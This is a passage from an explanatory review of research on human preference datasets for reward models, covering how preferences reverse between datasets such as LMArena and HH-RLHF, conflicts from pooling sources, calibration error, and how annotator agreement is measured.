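Annotators' written explanations provide some independent evidence that the features correspond to people's reasons. Some Community Alignment annotators explained why they chose a response, and Movva and colleagues kept these explanations out of the analysis. In 5,000 pairs, a language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations mentioned at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. However, the model was told to ignore direction, so praise for lists and complaints about them would both count as matches for a feature about lists. The check therefore supports the choice of features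 but not the signs of their effects.

### Preferences that reverse between datasets

Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so the features from one dataset do not correspond directly to those from another. To compare the datasets directly, Movva and colleagues chose 12 features general enough to occur in several of them. For 10,000 random pairs per dataset, GPT-5 mini marked which response showed each feature more, and they ran the same regression as before. They left out any feature present in fewer than 5% of a dataset's pairs. To estimate uncertainty, they used the bootstrap, redrawing the pairs at random many times, refitting the regression each time and reporting the range that covers the middle 95% of the estimates.

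Several features raise the win rate in one dataset and lower it in another. Reddit and LMArena tend to fall on one side, with HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment on the other:

- Flippant jokes help a response on Reddit and LMArena and hurt it in HH-RLHF.
- An informal tone is strongly preferred on LMArena, while in PRISM it has the largest effect of any of the 12 features, in the negative direction.
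- A critical stance that stresses harms and negative consequences helps on Reddit and hurts in Community Alignment.

The intervals matter because some of the effects are small. If a feature appears in 10% of 10,000 pairs, sampling alone gives the change in win rate a 95% interval of roughly ±6 points, so an effect of 3 points would be indistinguishable from zero. When Movva and colleagues analysed Reddit on its own, replying with a joke or one-liner instead of detailed guidance raised the win rate by only 3 points, and a curt, dismissive quip lowered it by 3. Reddit users may like good jokes without liking flippancy in general.

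The conflict over refusals is larger. It comes from the separate analyses of each dataset, so the features are similar but not identical.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
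| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 | 27% |

Movva and colleagues checked the pairs with the largest values of LMArena's refusal feature and found that most of the refusals correctly turned down toxic requests, while the winning response often contained unsafe content. This suggests that the feature doesn't mainly reflect annoyance at chatbots that refuse harmless requests. The penalty for avoiding sexual content also persisted after they removed every pair with an explicit refusal. However, another LMArena feature, described as producing explicit content instead of refusing, was worth only +1 point. Because these descriptions are loose, the overall pattern is more reliable than any one coefficient.

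Most of the datasets share a preference for direct, on-topic answers and for structured formatting over plain prose. In Community Alignment, a direct answer with practical suggestions gains 36 points, and prose in place of a list loses 48. Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold type) gains 19 points on LMArena. PRISM shows a slight preference in the other direction, with a gain of 5 points for a single high-level response without lists. Despite the strong average preference in Community Alignment, an estimated 18% of its annotators prefer paragraphs to lists.

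### Why a reversal need not be a difference in taste

As with transfer accuracy, the most important limitation is that the datasets contain different prompts. PRISM encouraged people to discuss contentious topics such as abortion and religion, where a flippant joke is probably a bad answer. The same person might enjoy a flippant joke in a Reddit thread about a cooking disaster, but neither the features nor the cross-dataset regression accounts for the prompt.

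A feature can lower a response's win rate even when annotators don't oppose the value it seems to represent. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowers a response's win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators place themselves in the centre or on the left. The pairs suggest that people marked these responses down because they had asked about something else. For example, one person asks for elegant outfits for a formal event, and a response opens by saying that sustainability should come first. Another asks how to build a website and gets advice about renewable-powered hosting. An annotator who cares a great deal about the environment could also mark these answers down.

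The datasets also differ in who wrote the responses and how they were labelled. Reddit's labels are upvotes on comments written by people, not judgments of a chatbot. Movva and colleagues kept only Reddit pairs in which the winning comment had at least ten upvotes and twice as many as the other. For PRISM, they compared the highest-ranked response with the lowest-ranked one. Both choices select pairs with clear winners, which probably makes the effects larger than in a dataset full of close calls. Differences in effect size between datasets are therefore hard to interpret, but this kind of selection is less likely to reverse an effect's sign.

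Mistakes by GPT-5 mini are another concern. Random mistakes would pull every effect towards zero, so they would hide conflicts rather than create them. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous because they could produce a false reversal, for example if the model confused jokes with another feature that is common in one dataset and rare in another. The bootstrap intervals would not reflect this problem. Having people mark a few hundred pairs from each dataset would help to rule it out.

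The effects are also correlations. The regressions control for length but not for accuracy, effort or other things that might accompany a feature. Movva and colleagues put the ten strongest features from each of five datasets into joint regressions, and 47 of the 50 stayed significant, so most are not duplicates of one another. An unlisted feature could still explain an effect. To test whether people react to a joke itself, for example, researchers could write two versions of the same answer, with and without the joke, and show both to each group of annotators. This would also hold the prompts constant.

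The share of the 12 features that reverse is also a poor measure of how much the datasets conflict overall, because Movva and colleagues picked the features partly because they looked interesting. A method can also miss a conflict by failing to find the feature involved. Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method in which a language model proposes the principles behind the labels, did not find LMArena's preference for unsafe responses when Movva and colleagues ran it on the same data.

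### Flipping 1,000 labels in LMArena

A reward model trained on LMArena's votes against refusals can learn to prefer unsafe responses. Movva and colleagues tested this by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in the pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature. They trained one Llama-3.2-3B reward model on the original labels and others on the altered labels, then evaluated them on RewardBench 2, a reward model benchmark on which guessing would score 25%.

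Flipping 1,000 labels raised the reward model's accuracy on the safety questions from 8.9% to 46.2%. Its accuracy on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original model's 95% confidence interval. By comparison with the 1,000 flipped labels, the two LMArena releases contained about 240,000 votes before filtering.

Like the 36% transfer accuracies, the starting figure is well below chance, so the model had learned to favour the unsafe answers. Changing the labels changed what the model learned, which is causal evidence about the labels' effect on the model, but not about why visitors voted as they did.

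Movva and colleagues call the flipped labels "misaligned", which is a judgment about what a chatbot ought to do. The visitors may have reported their preferences accurately, and flipping the labels replaces those preferences with a standard closer to the instructions behind the Harmless half of HH-RLHF. The researchers also recalculated LMArena's ratings with the same 1,000 labels flipped, and 16 of 30 chatbots moved by at least 50 points. On the Elo scale that LMArena uses, a 50-point lead corresponds to winning about 57% of votes.

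### Conflict between objectives as a single number

In *Hummer*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) divided each dataset by objective, such as helpfulness or honesty, rather than looking for individual features. They then measured how much training on one objective damages performance on the others, and called this measure Alignment Dimension Conflict (ADC).

They begin by training a reward model on the whole dataset and recording its accuracy *u<sub>s</sub>* on test pairs for each objective *s*. They then make a copy for each of the *n* objectives and train copy *i* further on objective *i* alone. Its new accuracy on objective *s* is *ū<sub>i,s</sub>*. The ADC is the average squared fall in accuracy on the objectives that a copy did not train on, with any improvement counted as zero:

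$$\text{ADC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{s \neq i} \big(\min\{\bar{u}_{i,s} - u_s,\, 0\}\big)^2$$

Suppose a dataset has two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness. If further training on helpfulness lowers accuracy on harmlessness by 12 points, and further training on harmlessness lowers accuracy on helpfulness by 5, the ADC is (144 + 25)/2, or 84.5. Wu and colleagues found a similar value, 85.04, for HH-RLHF using Llama 2 7B. UltraFeedback, with four objectives, scored 67.23. Their own dataset, Hummer, has six objectives and scored 11.04, or 14.35 without a sampling method they designed to balance the objectives during training.

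The ADC values are labelled as percentages, but they make more sense as squared percentage points. Taking square roots gives typical falls of about 9 percentage points for HH-RLHF, 8 for UltraFeedback and 3 for Hummer. HH-RLHF's ADC is nearly eight times Hummer's because its typical fall is about three times as large.

In a separate test, Wu and colleagues measured how HH-RLHF's two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness, affect reward models' scores for harmful responses. They gave the models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. One response in each pair was safe and the other was harmful. The model trained on all of HH-RLHF scored the harmful response higher 46.2% of the time. Further training on helpfulness raised this rate by 6.2 points, while further training on harmlessness lowered it by 22.5.

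A high ADC can also arise without conflicting preferences. The initial training lasted 1,000 steps and the further training 4,000, long enough for a copy to forget what it had learned about the other objectives. A single rule that depends on the prompt could also produce a high ADC, because a copy trained only on ordinary requests could forget how to judge dangerous ones. Random changes in accuracy don't cancel out either, because improvements count as zero. If accuracies changed at random with a standard deviation of 5 points, the expected ADC would be 12.5, slightly more than Hummer's.

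The comparison between datasets also depends heavily on AI annotation. Of the datasets Wu and colleagues scored, only HH-RLHF has labels from people. They built Hummer from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 had labelled, and used GPT-4 again to sort the pairs. GPT-4 first compared 400 pairs and named 37 qualities that made one response better. The researchers then instructed it to keep only independent qualities with minimal overlap, which left accuracy, conciseness, depth, empathy, tone and specificity. Finally, GPT-4 scored the responses on all six, and the researchers assigned each pair to the quality with the largest gap in scores. They had already discarded more than half of the original pairs because the two responses' overall scores were too close. Hummer's low ADC therefore shows that AI-labelled pairs can be selected and sorted so that the objectives interfere less.

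## Comparing one pooled reward model with separate ones

Developers usually train a single reward model on all their data, so they need to know whether pooling the data makes the model worse. Researchers can find out by training one reward model on the pooled data and a separate one on each source, then comparing the pooled model with each separate model on that source's test pairs. If every source follows the same scoring rule, the pooled model should do at least as well as the separate ones, because it trains on more examples of that rule. If it does worse on one source, it may have learned something from the others that doesn't hold for that source.

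### The same test for ordinary regressions

The economist Gregory Chow proposed a test of this kind for linear regressions in 1960. A researcher with two datasets fits one regression to both together, then a separate regression to each. Write *S<sub>P</sub>* for the pooled regression's sum of squared errors, *S*<sub>1</sub> and *S*<sub>2</sub> for those of the separate regressions, *k* for the number of coefficients in each regression and *N* for the total number of observations. The test statistic is

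$$F = \frac{(S_P - S_1 - S_2)/k}{(S_1 + S_2)/(N - 2k)}$$

The separate regressions always fit their own data at least as well as the pooled one because their coefficients can differ. *F* is used to test whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain. If the true coefficients are equal, *F* averages about 1 and follows a standard distribution, so the researcher can calculate how unlikely a larger value would be.

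The idea also applies to a Bradley–Terry model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features, with log-likelihoods in place of squared errors. A fine-tuned language model has billions of parameters and no standard distribution for *F*, so the idea does not apply and researchers compare accuracy on held-out pairs instead. Separate models have no built-in advantage on held-out pairs, and a pooled model should be more accurate if the rule is shared.

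Conflicting rules do not always make a pooled model less accurate. With unlimited data and capacity, it would predict a weighted average for each pair:

$$P_{\text{pool}}(A \succ B) = \sum_s w_s\, P_s(A \succ B)$$

Here *P<sub>s</sub>* is the chance that source *s*'s annotators prefer A, and *w<sub>s</sub>* is the chance that the pair came from source *s*, given its text. Suppose annotators with helpfulness instructions would choose A 90% of the time and annotators with harmlessness instructions 20%. If the pair is equally likely to have come from either source, the model predicts 55% and ranks A higher, which is wrong by the harmlessness standard. But if the text reveals the source, as a Reddit post does for Summarize, the model can apply that source's rule and do as well as a separate model. A pooled model that matches the separate ones may therefore have learned several conflicting rules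 and when to use each.

### Accuracy losses in the 2023 experiment

For the 2023 version of their paper, Zeng and colleagues pooled 17,106 pairs from each of their five sources and trained Pythia-1.4B on the mixture. They also trained on one source after another. The last column below shows the result when Harmless was the final source.

| Source | Separate model | Pooled, sources mixed | Change | Pooled, Harmless last |
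| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful | 66.75% | 57.14% | −9.61 | 60.45% |
| Harmless | 67.21% | 52.63% | −14.58 | 60.51% |
| OASST1 | 66.61% | 66.30% | −0.31 | 67.03% |
| WebGPT | 67.37% | 66.15% | −1.22 | 66.31% |
| Summarize | 58.44% | 58.25% | −0.19 | 58.06% |

The losses on Helpful and Harmless are about 7 and 10 standard errors, even if we treat the two models' accuracies as independent. The other three changes are within one standard error of zero. This pattern fits the transfer test, where Helpful and Harmless reversed each other's rankings.

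The size of the losses is less trustworthy, because the separate Helpful and Harmless models may each have trained on more pairs from their own source than the pooled model did. If so, part of the loss came from the pooled model having less relevant data.

An appendix experiment supports this suspicion. Zeng and colleagues trained the same small model on just Helpful and Harmless, using all of the roughly 43,000 pairs from each. It ranked 63.77% of Helpful pairs and 63.45% of Harmless pairs correctly, losses of only 3.0 and 3.8 points, even though these are the two most opposed sources. Harmless made up half of this pool but only a fifth of the larger one, where the other four sources all conflicted with it.

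The order of training also mattered. Accuracy on Harmless was 53.7% when it came fourth of the five sources and 60.5% when it came last. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the model is less likely to forget what it saw recently, but that can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy was 59.6% when Harmless came first. A 1.4-billion-parameter model could reach 60% on both halves of HH-RLHF at once, so at least some of the 14.58-point loss came from the training rather than from a contradiction in the labels that no model could resolve.

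### Does a larger model solve the problem?

A small reward model can lose accuracy when trained on pooled data even if the sources never contradict each other. For example, a rule that reverses for dangerous requests is harder to learn than the rule for either half of HH-RLHF alone. If this difficulty explains the whole loss, a more capable model should lose less accuracy. A larger model would not help when two people want different answers to the same prompt, because its input doesn't identify which of them is judging.

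The final version of the paper adds Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B and 13B. Their accuracy losses are much smaller than those reported in 2023, but so is the loss for Pythia-1.4B. The researchers had also changed the learning rate and used more data, so comparing the two versions of the paper doesn't isolate the effect of model size.

Anthropic's experiments on HH-RLHF are better evidence that model size matters, because they used the same setup for seven models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. When the researchers made mistakes on Harmless pairs count ten times as much during training, accuracy on Helpful fell by 7.4% for the smallest model and by 1.5% for the largest. They also found that large models trained on HH-RLHF and Summarize together did as well on each dataset as models trained on that dataset alone. The prompts in those two datasets look nothing alike, so a model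 could easily apply a different standard to each.

A small loss in a large model therefore does not show that the sources share one standard. A cleaner test would be to train the same pooled model twice, once with the source's name added to every prompt. Both versions would have the same capacity and data, so any gain in accuracy would have to come from adding the name. But the name might improve accuracy only because the model no longer has to identify the source, so it would help to repeat the test at several model sizes.

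### Expected calibration error

Accuracy measures only whether the model ranked a pair correctly, not how confident it was. The difference between two rewards implies a preference probability, which can be wrong even if the ranking is right. The usual measure of this error is expected calibration error (ECE), which *RewardUQ* (2026) defines for reward models as the average gap between predicted and observed preference probabilities.

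For a pair with reward difference Δ, the model's confidence in its own choice is σ(|Δ|), which is at least 50%. Zeng and colleagues sort the test pairs into ten bins by confidence. They compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of pairs the model ranked correctly, then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\big|$$

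Suppose a test set has 1,000 pairs that fall into three of the bins, and every pair in a bin has the same confidence.

| Pairs | Confidence | Ranked correctly | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| 300 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.018 |
| 200 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.030 |

The ECE is 0.058, and the model is overconfident in every bin. Halving all its scores lowers the three confidence levels to 0.52, 0.62 and 0.77, and the ECE to about 0.014. Accuracy is still 61% because every ranking stays the same.

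In the final version, Llama 2 7B models trained and tested on one source each had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.0334. The pooled model averaged 0.0570 over the same five test sets, so pooling made the predicted probabilities less reliable. On Harmless alone, pooling raised ECE from 0.0225 to 0.0386.

Zeng and colleagues attribute this to "over-rewarding", meaning that the pooled model's reward differences are larger than its accuracy justifies. On the Harmless test set, the pooled model gave 168 extreme positive differences averaging 1.21, compared with 152 averaging 1.07 for the model trained on Harmless. Anthropic, by contrast, found that its models trained on both Helpful and Harmless were slightly underconfident, while those trained on Helpful alone were very well calibrated. ECE measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy but not its direction, so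 it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

Small differences in ECE should also be interpreted cautiously, because ECE averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, so chance gaps in different bins don't cancel out. A perfectly calibrated model tested on 2,300 pairs would have an expected ECE of about 0.015 if the pairs were spread evenly over five bins from 50% to 100%, and about 0.021 with ten bins.

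### Reweighting the sources with MORE

Zeng and colleagues propose a training method, Multi-Objective Reward learning (MORE), to reduce the damage from pooling. They model each source's reward as a shared part plus a "drift" specific to that source, and try to learn the shared part. MORE updates each source's weight in the loss at every training step, whereas ordinary pooling keeps the weights fixed.

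Each batch contains pairs from every source. For source *i*, let *g<sub>i</sub>* be the gradient of its loss, which determines how training on that source alone would change the parameters. The weights λ<sub>*i*</sub> are the ones that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

$$\lambda = \arg\min_{\lambda} \Big\| \sum_i \lambda_i g_i \Big\|^2, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

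For example, if a model has only two parameters and two sources give the gradients (1, 3) and (1, −1), the gradients match on the first parameter and have opposite signs on the second. Equal weights give (1, 1), which moves the second parameter in the same direction as the first source's gradient would. MORE gives the first source a weight of ¼ and the second ¾, which produces (1, 0), so the first parameter still changes but the conflicting changes to the second cancel. To save computation, Zeng and colleagues calculate the weights from the gradients of the model's final layer only, averaging each new gradient with those from earlier steps.

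The method does not always separate shared preferences from conflicting ones cleanly. If two gradients point the same way and one is three times as long, the method puts all the weight on the shorter one. A gradient can be short because the model already fits that source well or because the labels are too noisy for the model to learn much from them, and neither indicates that the source represents what people have in common.

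In the 2023 experiment, MORE raised accuracy on Harmless from 52.63% to 61.85% and the five-source average from 60.09% to 62.35%. Training on Harmless last did about as well, averaging 62.46%, but finding the best order takes trial and error.

With Llama 2 7B in the final version, the gain from MORE was in calibration. On Helpful and Harmless, MORE cut the average ECE from 0.0284 to 0.0143, about as low as expected for a perfectly calibrated model, and left accuracy almost unchanged. Over all five test sets, the average ECE fell less, from 0.0570 to 0.0458, which closed about half of the gap between the pooled and separate models.

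However, MORE was less well calibrated than ordinary mixing when the 2023 pool contained only Helpful and Harmless (an ECE of 0.051 versus 0.032). Zeng and colleagues suggest that two sources offer too little variety for the method to work well.

### Calibration and the tuned language model

Zeng and colleagues argue that ECE matters because it predicts how well a reward model will train a language model. They tested this with rejection sampling. For each prompt, they generated several responses with Alpaca, an open language model from Stanford, and fine-tuned Alpaca on the response that the reward model scored highest. GPT-4 then compared the tuned models' answers, for example by choosing the more harmless of two. The researchers report that better-calibrated reward models tended to produce better language models.

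Better calibration is unlikely to be what made Alpaca better, because rejection sampling uses only the ranking of responses. Halving all the scores in the worked example cut ECE by three quarters but would not change the top response. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) proves more generally that stretching or shifting the scores, without reversing their order, changes neither the accuracy on pairs nor the best of several responses. A reward model that led to a better Alpaca must therefore have ranked some responses differently, and low ECE may only be correlated with better rankings.

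Reinforcement learning, by contrast, uses the size of the scores. It usually balances reward against a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, so doubling the scores halves the penalty's relative weight. In a reinforcement-learning experiment on PRISM, Raj found that training with uncorrected rewards collapsed as the language model moved away from its starting point, while training with recalibrated rewards remained stable. Calibration could therefore matter more in reinforcement learning than in the Alpaca experiment.

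### Why low calibration error does not rule out mixing

A model's ECE can be zero both when annotators have completely opposed preferences and when they have none. Suppose half of the annotators always prefer response A and the other half always prefer B, on every pair in the dataset. A model that gives every response the same score predicts a 50% chance that A is preferred, and A is preferred 50% of the time, so its ECE is zero. Its ECE would also be zero if every annotator tossed a coin.

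Calculating ECE separately for each source is more informative than calculating it only on the pool. Suppose one source's annotators choose A 90% of the time, another's choose it 30% of the time, and the pool contains equal amounts of data from each. A pooled model that cannot identify the source predicts 60%. This matches the overall rate, so its ECE on the pool is zero, but it is off by 30 points on each source. These errors show that the sources differ, but not necessarily in which response they favour. If the second source chose A 60% of the time, both would favour A, but a pooled prediction of 75% would still be off by 15 points on each.

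Differences in how people use a rating scale can produce similar errors. PRISM's annotators scored responses from 0 to 100, and some used a wider range or gave higher scores overall. Raj fitted a scale and an offset for each of 1,394 annotators, pulling the estimates towards the group average where data were scarce. This reduced the typical error in predicting a person's scores by 8.58% compared with using one scale for everybody. Accuracy in predicting which response in a pair a person preferred was 68.34% with either method. The pooled scale was therefore wrong for individuals, but correcting it did not require giving anyone a different ranking. The correction also could not detect differences in ranking, because all but one annotator received a positive scale, which keeps responses in the same order. The unchanged accuracy therefore does not show that people agreed.

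ECE can be misleading if the test labels are majority votes. Suppose 70% of people prefer A and the model correctly predicts 70%. The majority label is always A, so the model is right every time, and its 70% confidence counts as a 30-point error. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the problem in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, using ChaosNLI, where 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another. A predictor that output the exact vote shares had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary language model. Rescaling that model's confidence lowered its ECE to 0.03 but only reduced its average distance from the real vote shares from 0.26 to 0.22.

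Calibrating to the majority can make a model worse at predicting individuals. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) built an artificial dataset in which annotators split 70 to 30 on one group of items. When they adjusted a classifier's confidence to fit the majority labels, its ECE fell from 3.25% to 1.11% against those labels but rose from 6.26% to 9.64% against labels drawn from individual annotators. On real datasets, none of which contained preference data, they found that one randomly chosen annotator's label per item worked as well for calibration as the full set of votes.

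Single labels like those in HH-RLHF are therefore suitable for measuring calibration, as long as the annotators are a fair sample. OASST1's merged rankings are unsuitable because they record a consensus, and a reward model that correctly predicts how often volunteers disagree would look underconfident on them. The merging alone could cause part of any difference in ECE between OASST1 and the other sources.

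When each pair has several labels, researchers can train on the share of votes each response received instead of only which response won, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does with MultiPref and HelpSteer2. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) fine-tunes AI judges to match the distribution of human preferences, which lowers their expected calibration error (ECE).

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. They train several reward models and require the share of models that prefer a response to match the share of annotators who prefer it, on each pair rather than on average within a bin. On four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two to four models together matched the votes better than any single model that always gives one response in a pair its full support.

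That comparison does not show that the annotators had several distinct tastes, because it treats the single model's choice as a 100% prediction. If 63% of annotators prefer A, predicting A with 100% probability gives a squared error of 0.37², or 0.14. A single Bradley–Terry model with a reward difference of 0.53 predicts 63% and has no error. Halpern and colleagues also note that infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences can produce the same vote shares. Without annotator identities, we cannot tell which mixture produced them, even if a model predicts every vote share exactly.

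## Measuring disagreement when several people label the same pair

When several people label the same preference pair, researchers can count how often the annotators disagree using only the individual labels, without training a reward model. Everyone sees the same prompt and two responses, so differences in topic or length between datasets cannot explain the disagreement. It is still hard to tell whether two annotators who disagree want different things, or whether each would also contradict their own label if asked again.

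### Correcting agreement for chance

Raw agreement is the share of pairs that two annotators label the same way. Suppose Mia and Tom both judge the same ten pairs, choosing response A, response B or a tie for each. The table shows how often each combination of labels occurred.

| | Tom: A | Tom: tie | Tom: B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mia: A | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Mia: tie | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
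| Mia: B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 1 | 4 | 10 |

They gave the same label to six pairs, so raw agreement is 60%. But they would sometimes have matched by luck. If each had handed out the same number of labels at random, they would have matched on 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 43% of pairs. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.60 - 0.43}{1 - 0.43} = 0.30$$

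Here *P<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *P<sub>e</sub>* the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

This version treats a tie against A as just as bad as B against A. Quadratic weights make large disagreements count for more. A choice against a tie is one step apart and costs 1, while opposite choices are two steps apart and cost 2², or 4. Mia and Tom's four disagreements cost 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10, an average of 1.0 per pair. Random labels in the same proportions would cost 1.74 on average, so

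$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e} = 1 - \frac{1.0}{1.74} = 0.43$$

If two annotators use each label equally often, weighted kappa equals the correlation between their scores.

Krippendorff's alpha has the same form but calculates the expected disagreement differently. It pools all 20 labels (11 for A, 2 ties and 7 for B) and averages the squared distance between two labels drawn from the pool, which gives 1.81. Alpha is therefore 1 − 1.0/1.81, or 0.45. Because it doesn't require an estimate of each annotator's labeling habits, it also works when different people label different pairs and some labels are missing.

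Chance agreement matters most when one label dominates. Two people who each randomly mark 90% of responses as safe will agree 82% of the time. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, covers this problem among others. Preference labels rarely have it if the order of the responses is random. With two options and no ties, chance agreement is then 50%, and kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one.

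### The rates reported for common datasets

Most large datasets have one label per pair, so their makers measured agreement on a shared subset. Stiennon and colleagues drew 10–20% of each labeler's questions from a common pool. Nakano and colleagues completed about 100 WebGPT comparisons themselves, then gave the same ones to every labeler. When one label was neutral and the other was not, they counted it as half an agreement.

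Two other OpenAI papers are useful for comparison. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reports separate agreement rates for the labelers who produced the training data and for a second group who did not. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labelers picked the best of four texts, so two labelers choosing at random would agree only 25% of the time.

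| Project | Comparison | Raw agreement | Approximate kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarize | Labelers with one another | 72% | 0.44 |
| WebGPT | Labelers with one another | 73% | 0.46 |
| WebGPT | Labelers with researchers | 74% | 0.48 |
| InstructGPT | Training labelers with one another | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT | Held-out labelers with one another | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers with researchers | 63% | 0.26 |
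| Safe RLHF, helpfulness | Crowdworkers with one another | 69.0% | 0.38 |
| Safe RLHF, safety | Crowdworkers with one another | 66.5% | 0.33 |
| 2019 experiment, sentiment | Labelers with authors | 44% | 0.25 |
| 2019 experiment, summaries | Labelers with authors | 38% | 0.17 |

The kappas follow from the raw agreement rates and the number of options. Corrected for chance, the 44% agreement from 2019 and the 63% for HH-RLHF give almost the same kappa.

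These figures depend heavily on which responses the annotators compare, so none of them is a fixed property of the annotators. On Summarize, agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. A project can raise its agreement rate just by pairing good responses with very bad ones.

Quality control can also raise agreement between labelers. Stiennon and colleagues judged labelers partly by how often they agreed with the researchers, and fired the lowest performers. That removes careless people, but it would also remove careful people whose idea of a good summary differs from the researchers'. High agreement after such screening is therefore weak evidence of how much the public would agree. The researchers also found that leaving out the workers with poorer agreement did not make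 the reward model more accurate, so those workers' labels must have been somewhat informative.

One Summarize result is close to what noise alone would produce. Taking the most common label from three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Suppose every pair has a better summary, and each labeler and researcher independently picks it 83% of the time. Two people would then agree on 72% of pairs, and the majority of three labelers would agree with a researcher on 78%, within a point of the observed rate. Lasting differences in taste aren't needed to explain the result, but this doesn't show that the disagreement was noise, because other models can also fit two numbers.

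### Diverging pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement in two datasets. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs, each labelled by four people from a group of 189, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs, each labelled by three to five people from a group of about 1,000. MultiPref's annotators marked their preferences as slight or significant, while HelpSteer2's scored each response. To make the two comparable, Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point gap between a HelpSteer2 annotator's two scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

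They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred opposite responses and at least one of them had a significant preference, not just a slight one.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with significant preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |

MultiPref annotators disagree more than HelpSteer2 annotators by the first measure and by kappa, but less by the stricter measure, which requires strong preferences in both directions. The different scales may explain part of this reversal, because a two-point gap between separate scores need not mean the same thing as calling one response significantly better. The number of annotators also matters, because a fifth annotator can split a pair on which four agreed but can't make a split pair unanimous.

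A kappa of 0.268 is low, meaning that one annotator's label only weakly predicts another's. The correlation is about 0.27 if annotators use the scale in the same way. Whatever causes the disagreement, a developer who collects one MultiPref label per pair learns rather little about what the next person would choose.

### Ten causes of disagreement

To find out why annotators disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 random diverging pairs from each dataset and developed a list of ten causes in four classes: task underspecification, response style, refusals and errors. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

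| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task underspecification | 20% | 22% | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself and the other displays a command prompt |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% | A long and a short answer about which necklace to give |
| Format | 20% | 32% | A numbered list and a set of headings comparing two styles of hot pot |
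| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Two bean recipes in the style of the poem "Jabberwocky" |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% | A more and a less technical account of Schrödinger's cat |
| Safety | 16% | 0% | Listing ways to physically discipline a pet, or objecting to the idea |
| Capabilities | 4% | 4% | Attempting a garbled sum, or declaring it impossible |
| Comply vs. refuse | 5% | 4% | Helping or declining to design a game about overthrowing the US government |
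| Refuse vs. refuse | 20% | 0% | Two ways of rejecting the premise of a loaded question about Latinos |
| Errors | 14% | 24% | A false statement in an answer about number theory |

Verbosity is the most common cause in both datasets. They differ most in safety and competing refusals, which are common in MultiPref and absent from the HelpSteer2 sample, probably because MultiPref includes some prompts from the Harmless half of HH-RLHF. With samples this small, a figure such as 38% could easily be off by ten points.

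Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to see whether they identified the same causes. Cohen's kappa was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, with two researchers counted as agreeing only when they listed exactly the same causes for a pair.

They also calculated Krippendorff's alpha with a distance called MASI, which gives partial credit when two lists overlap. If one reader lists verbosity and format and another lists only verbosity, they share one of two causes. MASI multiplies that half by two thirds because one list contains the other, which gives a similarity of one third. Alpha was 0.68 on MultiPref and 0.62 on HelpSteer2. Krippendorff suggested 0.8 as the usual standard and 0.667 as the lowest value for tentative conclusions, so the readers' agreement was moderate.

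The taxonomy gives some support to Zhang and colleagues' view that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotator errors. It shows that sensible people might well choose differently on many of the pairs that divided annotators. If annotators had disagreed mainly over gibberish or plain falsehoods, carelessness would have been the more obvious explanation. The taxonomy also identifies which qualities to test.

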